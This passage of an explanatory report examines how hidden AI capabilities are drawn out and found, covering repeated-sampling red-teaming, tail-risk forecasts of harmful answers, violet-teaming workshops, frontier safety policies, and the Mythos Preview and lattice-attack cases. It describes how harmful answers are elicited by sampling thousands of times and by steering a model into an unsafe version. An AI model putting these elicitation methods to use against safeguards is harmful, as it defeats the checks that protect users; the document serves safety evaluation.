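where *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise, and only right answers earn a reward of 1. If *β* is 0.1, the right answer's share rises to 99.6 per cent. Test scores would leap although the model had been able to give that answer all along. An answer with a starting probability of one in 10²⁰ would remain practically impossible, and the model would never produce it during training, so it would never earn the reward.

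Li and Liu distinguish four situations.

| What the base model can do | What further training does | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Already does the task reliably | Makes it more consistent | Elicitation |
| Succeeds rarely, but does so in many tries | Makes success common | Elicitation |
| Cannot complete a long series of unlikely steps by ordinary sampling | Helps only with search, tools or rewards for partial progress | Creation |
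| Cannot produce the behaviour at all | Needs new information or a different model | Creation |

Learning from a stronger model can also count as creating a new capability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides of the debate, reports evidence that it lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't solve even in many tries.

The criterion is sensible, but whether training counts as elicitation or creation depends on how many tries the budget allows. A model that solves a 20-step problem once in a million tries is very unlikely to solve it in 64, so under that budget, training that makes it succeed would count as creation. With a budget of several million tries, the same training would count as elicitation. Li and Liu accept this and say that there is no single way to measure accessible support.

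Whether later training draws out an ability or creates it determines whether the ability was latent, and so when the delay begins. If the training only draws it out, the ability appeared with the base model, and everyone who downloaded that model has had it from the start. If the training creates it, the ability appeared later, just as the mistake in FFmpeg became dangerous only when programmers changed the code around it. A claim that an ability is latent should therefore state a budget, such as 100 tries or $1,000 of training. The effort required matters more for judging the danger than whether the ability is called latent. An ability that anyone can create for $5,000 is more worrying than one that takes $50 million to draw out.

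*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much further training can add. From the scores of about 7,000 model versions, it estimates a ceiling for each amount of initial training, a score that only 2 per cent of finished models should exceed. This ceiling would rise over time if developers kept finding better ways to draw out abilities. It stayed roughly the same on four of six tests, but kept rising in mathematics. Base models were already close to the ceiling on a test of knowledge, but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

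This suggests that further training brings out a lot of hidden reasoning but few hidden facts. However, the study compares different models instead of retesting the same one each year, so some of the rise in mathematics performance may come from newer base models trained on better data. The six tests also cover a small part of what people might ask a model to do.

### Abilities nobody knows and uses nobody has considered

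Sometimes people know what a system can do but have not thought of the harm it makes possible. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, used AI to look for new medicines. They had not considered that their software could look for toxic molecules instead until a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited them to a conference on security concerns in their field (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*).

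Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a colleague tested on a computer whether AI for drug discovery could be repurposed to design biochemical weapons. It worked well enough to alarm them, and they published a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the work established plausibility. It did not show that anyone could turn the results into a weapon, which would take materials, skill and a laboratory.

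The software was already doing what its makers expected, so they needed someone to ask a different question. A larger budget or a cleverer prompt would not have revealed this danger. Conversely, a person who has thought of every possible misuse will still miss an ability if the model fails when asked in the ordinary way. The older cases include both kinds of ignorance.

| | Harmful use recognised | Harmful use not recognised |
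|---|---|---|
| **Ability known** | Voice cloning, whose makers warned of fraud | Drug-design software before the invitation; mustard gas in 1860, when Guthrie knew it raised blisters |
| **Ability not known** | GPT-5.3 Codex's longer cyberattacks, before the larger budget | The relative of tabun that Schall made in 1898, if it was as toxic as its family suggests |

No AI model appears in the last cell, because anyone who could name an example would already have found the ability.

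In hacking, the harmful use is usually easy to think of. As Clark points out, a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so most of the uncertainty is about what the model can do. In other fields, the people who best understand a system may know little about weapons or crime. The drug designers knew their software thoroughly, but they began to think about its misuse only after an invitation from specialists in chemical defence.

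## Can testers find dangerous uses before attackers do?

Testers sometimes find a danger before attackers do, as the drug designers did once somebody asked them the right question. But testers can try only a tiny share of what the public will try, so a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests, chosen independently from the kind that real users send, and none produces a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate the test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

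(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

The true rate of harmful answers may be zero, but it could also be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that would be 300,000 harmful answers a day. To lower this upper limit to one a day, the testers would need about three billion test results with no harmful answers.

A model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent.

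Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen after release:

1. Send the model perhaps 1,000 test requests. For each, estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour, even if it is far too small to show up in one try.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates these probabilities to how rare such requests are.
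4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. If *Q(n)* is the probability of harm for the worst request in about *n*, then

log(1 / Q(n)) ∝ n^(−k)

where *k* is a constant fitted to the test results. In an invented example, the worst request in 100 produces harm one time in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 one time in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase. The worst request in 100,000 would then succeed about one time in 60, although nothing in the test had come close to that.

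Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts for the worst request, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

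A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is still much better than the clean test, which gives no forecast. The larger problem is that Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones spans six. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, but attackers change their requests when one fails. Most of their experiments measured the chance of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken too much computation.

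Angell and colleagues criticise that last shortcut and offer another way to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers often. They then give each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

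Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs is easier than finding out what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour before release. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until some examples turn up and then trains on those. For the rarest behaviours, even finding those first examples may be impossible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

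All these methods also need somebody to name the harmful behaviour first, so none of them would have led the drug designers to look for poisons.

### Searching on purpose

Developers usually begin by testing, before release, whether a model can do specific dangerous tasks from a list. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that most of these tests are much easier than the task people fear. A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. He proposes preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky thinks that if a model passed, its developer should act as though the danger might well be real, because no better test would remain.

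Expert red teams and bounties, which pay outsiders for each problem they report, add people and skill to the search for dangerous uses. But companies generally offer bounties for kinds of problems they have already described, so bounties are better at finding more examples of a known danger than at finding a new one.

Structured foresight tries to identify which dangers testers should look for. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on a hypothetical AI system that would monitor samples from people and the environment for signs of disease. "Violet teaming" combines attack and defence with questions about how people and institutions would use a technology. Groups of four or five experts, including biologists, security analysts and officials, discussed the system in three sessions of about an hour each. They first chose its most useful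 abilities, then played well-funded attackers deciding whether to acquire it, and finally played officials who had to put it into service safely.

The groups playing attackers found that using this system to design more dangerous pathogens was less efficient and more complicated than other methods, although policy discussions at the time often warned that AI tools would help people do this. They thought an attacker would do better to corrupt the system's data or hack it. A flood of false alarms could distract officials from a real attack or make them stop trusting the system. As with encryption in the 1980s, the widely feared use was not the most likely one. One group's remedy for a faked laboratory result was to telephone the laboratory, which nobody would have discovered by testing only the software.

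The result applies to an imaginary system for detecting disease, not to AI that designs proteins or answers questions about viruses. Nobody tested whether the new routes would work, and no comparison group tackled the same problem in the ordinary way. Still, the exercise was cheap, and it addressed the common objection that safety testers look where they already expect danger. The organisers say the most novel ideas came in the open-ended discussions, when the experts considered possibilities the organisers had not imagined.

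In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. No company committed to a process for finding previously unknown kinds of risk, and all twelve scored 10 per cent or less on that criterion. Nine scored 10 per cent or less on having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release.

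The policies also make little allowance for abilities that people later draw out of a model. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on whether their tests account for gains from further training, added tools and similar improvements. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent each. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months to account for such gains. The rule is sensible, but six months is a long time when a bigger token budget can make a model much better at hacking almost immediately.

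These scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its policy requires. Some policies may also have changed since the review came out in December 2025.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

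According to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May, some of them decades old. Anthropic had also scanned over a thousand open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in those projects. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious.

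Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This was partly because many of the reports were recent, but several maintainers also said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Finding a flaw before attackers do protects users only once they install the fix.

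Some people doubted that Mythos was as good as Anthropic said. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. But AISI was able to test it and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which would take professionals days.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure the ability to write attacks that exploit known flaws, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

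The gain in the second ability, finding flaws, was much less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools to check it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Earlier models might therefore have found many of the ten thousand flaws if someone had paid to run them.

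If so, attackers could have searched for those flaws before April, and restricting Mythos Preview mainly protected the public from its skill at writing attacks. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years. That is hard to check, but it is plausible because the NSA secretly used the flaw that WannaCry later exploited.

Restricting a model also slows defenders who don't have access to it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. A hospital or a small software firm had no access in April, although it would benefit when those companies fixed software it used. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October opened a wider programme to which qualifying security professionals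 can apply. In the meantime, defenders without access could still use generally available models. Anthropic's business customers used one to repair more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company launched a security tool for them.

### The lattice results

The second case is a danger that nobody can exploit yet. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the encryption now in use, so governments and companies are moving to replacements. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, hide secrets in lattices, which are grids with hundreds of dimensions. Finding a way around the grid is easy with the secret key and very hard without it.

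Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on the lattices themselves, and the company published the result on 30 November. For certain problems related to the two standards, the computation the attack needs grows "quasi-polynomially" with the size of the problem, which is much slower than exponential growth.

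An invented example shows why that can matter in theory but not in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³.

| Size of problem | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁷²⁸ steps |

The new attack is far better on the large problem and far worse on the small one.

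Anthropic had shown its results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack, when used against the standards as people use them, needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems.

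The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA the same week in urging a fast move.

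Like Young and Yung's paper on extortion by encryption, this warning came before a technology needed for the attack existed. This attack needs a large quantum computer, and nobody knows when one will be built.

Two successes are too few to show how often testers find dangerous uses before attackers do, especially since the developer chose to announce them. Both come from fields where results are easy to check. An engineer can run an attack on a copy of the software, and a mathematician can check a proof. But testers who suspect that a model could help with a biological weapon cannot safely make the weapon to find out, so they have to rely on substitutes such as Karnofsky's harmless task.

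### Using the head start

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. For hacking, AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months. It can be much shorter if somebody leaks or steals the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began offering it to researchers.

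Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling who can use a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can afford to build it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less help to terrorists, but also to students and doctors. They therefore want society to prepare for the capability to spread, and they distinguish three kinds of preparation, which they illustrate with emails that trick employees into giving away secrets:

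- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for example by keeping staff contact details private.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and limiting who can see sensitive files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage from an attack that succeeds, for example by having planted false documents among the real ones.

Preparation works only if it is finished before the buffer ends. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. A four-month buffer is easily long enough to fix one such flaw, but not thousands that reach the same few volunteers. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, so a buffer of months would be almost useless unless that work had started earlier.

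Developers can save some of that time by deciding in advance what they will do. Karnofsky recommends commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if they are not. He would limit these commitments to capabilities that could plausibly appear soon, could cause tens of billions of dollars of damage, and need safeguards that take a long time to prepare. In December 2024, he suggested six such capabilities, including dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. That is a fairly good description of Mythos Preview, which appeared 16 months later.

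A company that sets a threshold decides when it must act before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. But a threshold that relies on a word like "dramatically" is open to dispute, and eight of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored 10 per cent or less on giving thresholds in numbers. None scored above 50 per cent on a clear commitment to stop if safeguards fell short. Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed similar capabilities without equivalent ones. Similarly, the Hague bans on bombing from the air did not apply in wars involving non-members.

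Developers also must decide how much to publish, because a warning can inform attackers as well as defenders. The usual rule for software is to wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing details, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. For many flaws without a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Even a well-timed announcement exposes people who are slow to update. According to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, attackers often exploit a flaw in the week of its disclosure, while many companies install fixes only on scheduled dates.

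Publishing the lattice attack in full was easier to justify. Nobody can carry it out yet, and cryptographers need the details to learn, before the world finishes adopting the standards, whether a better version would threaten them.
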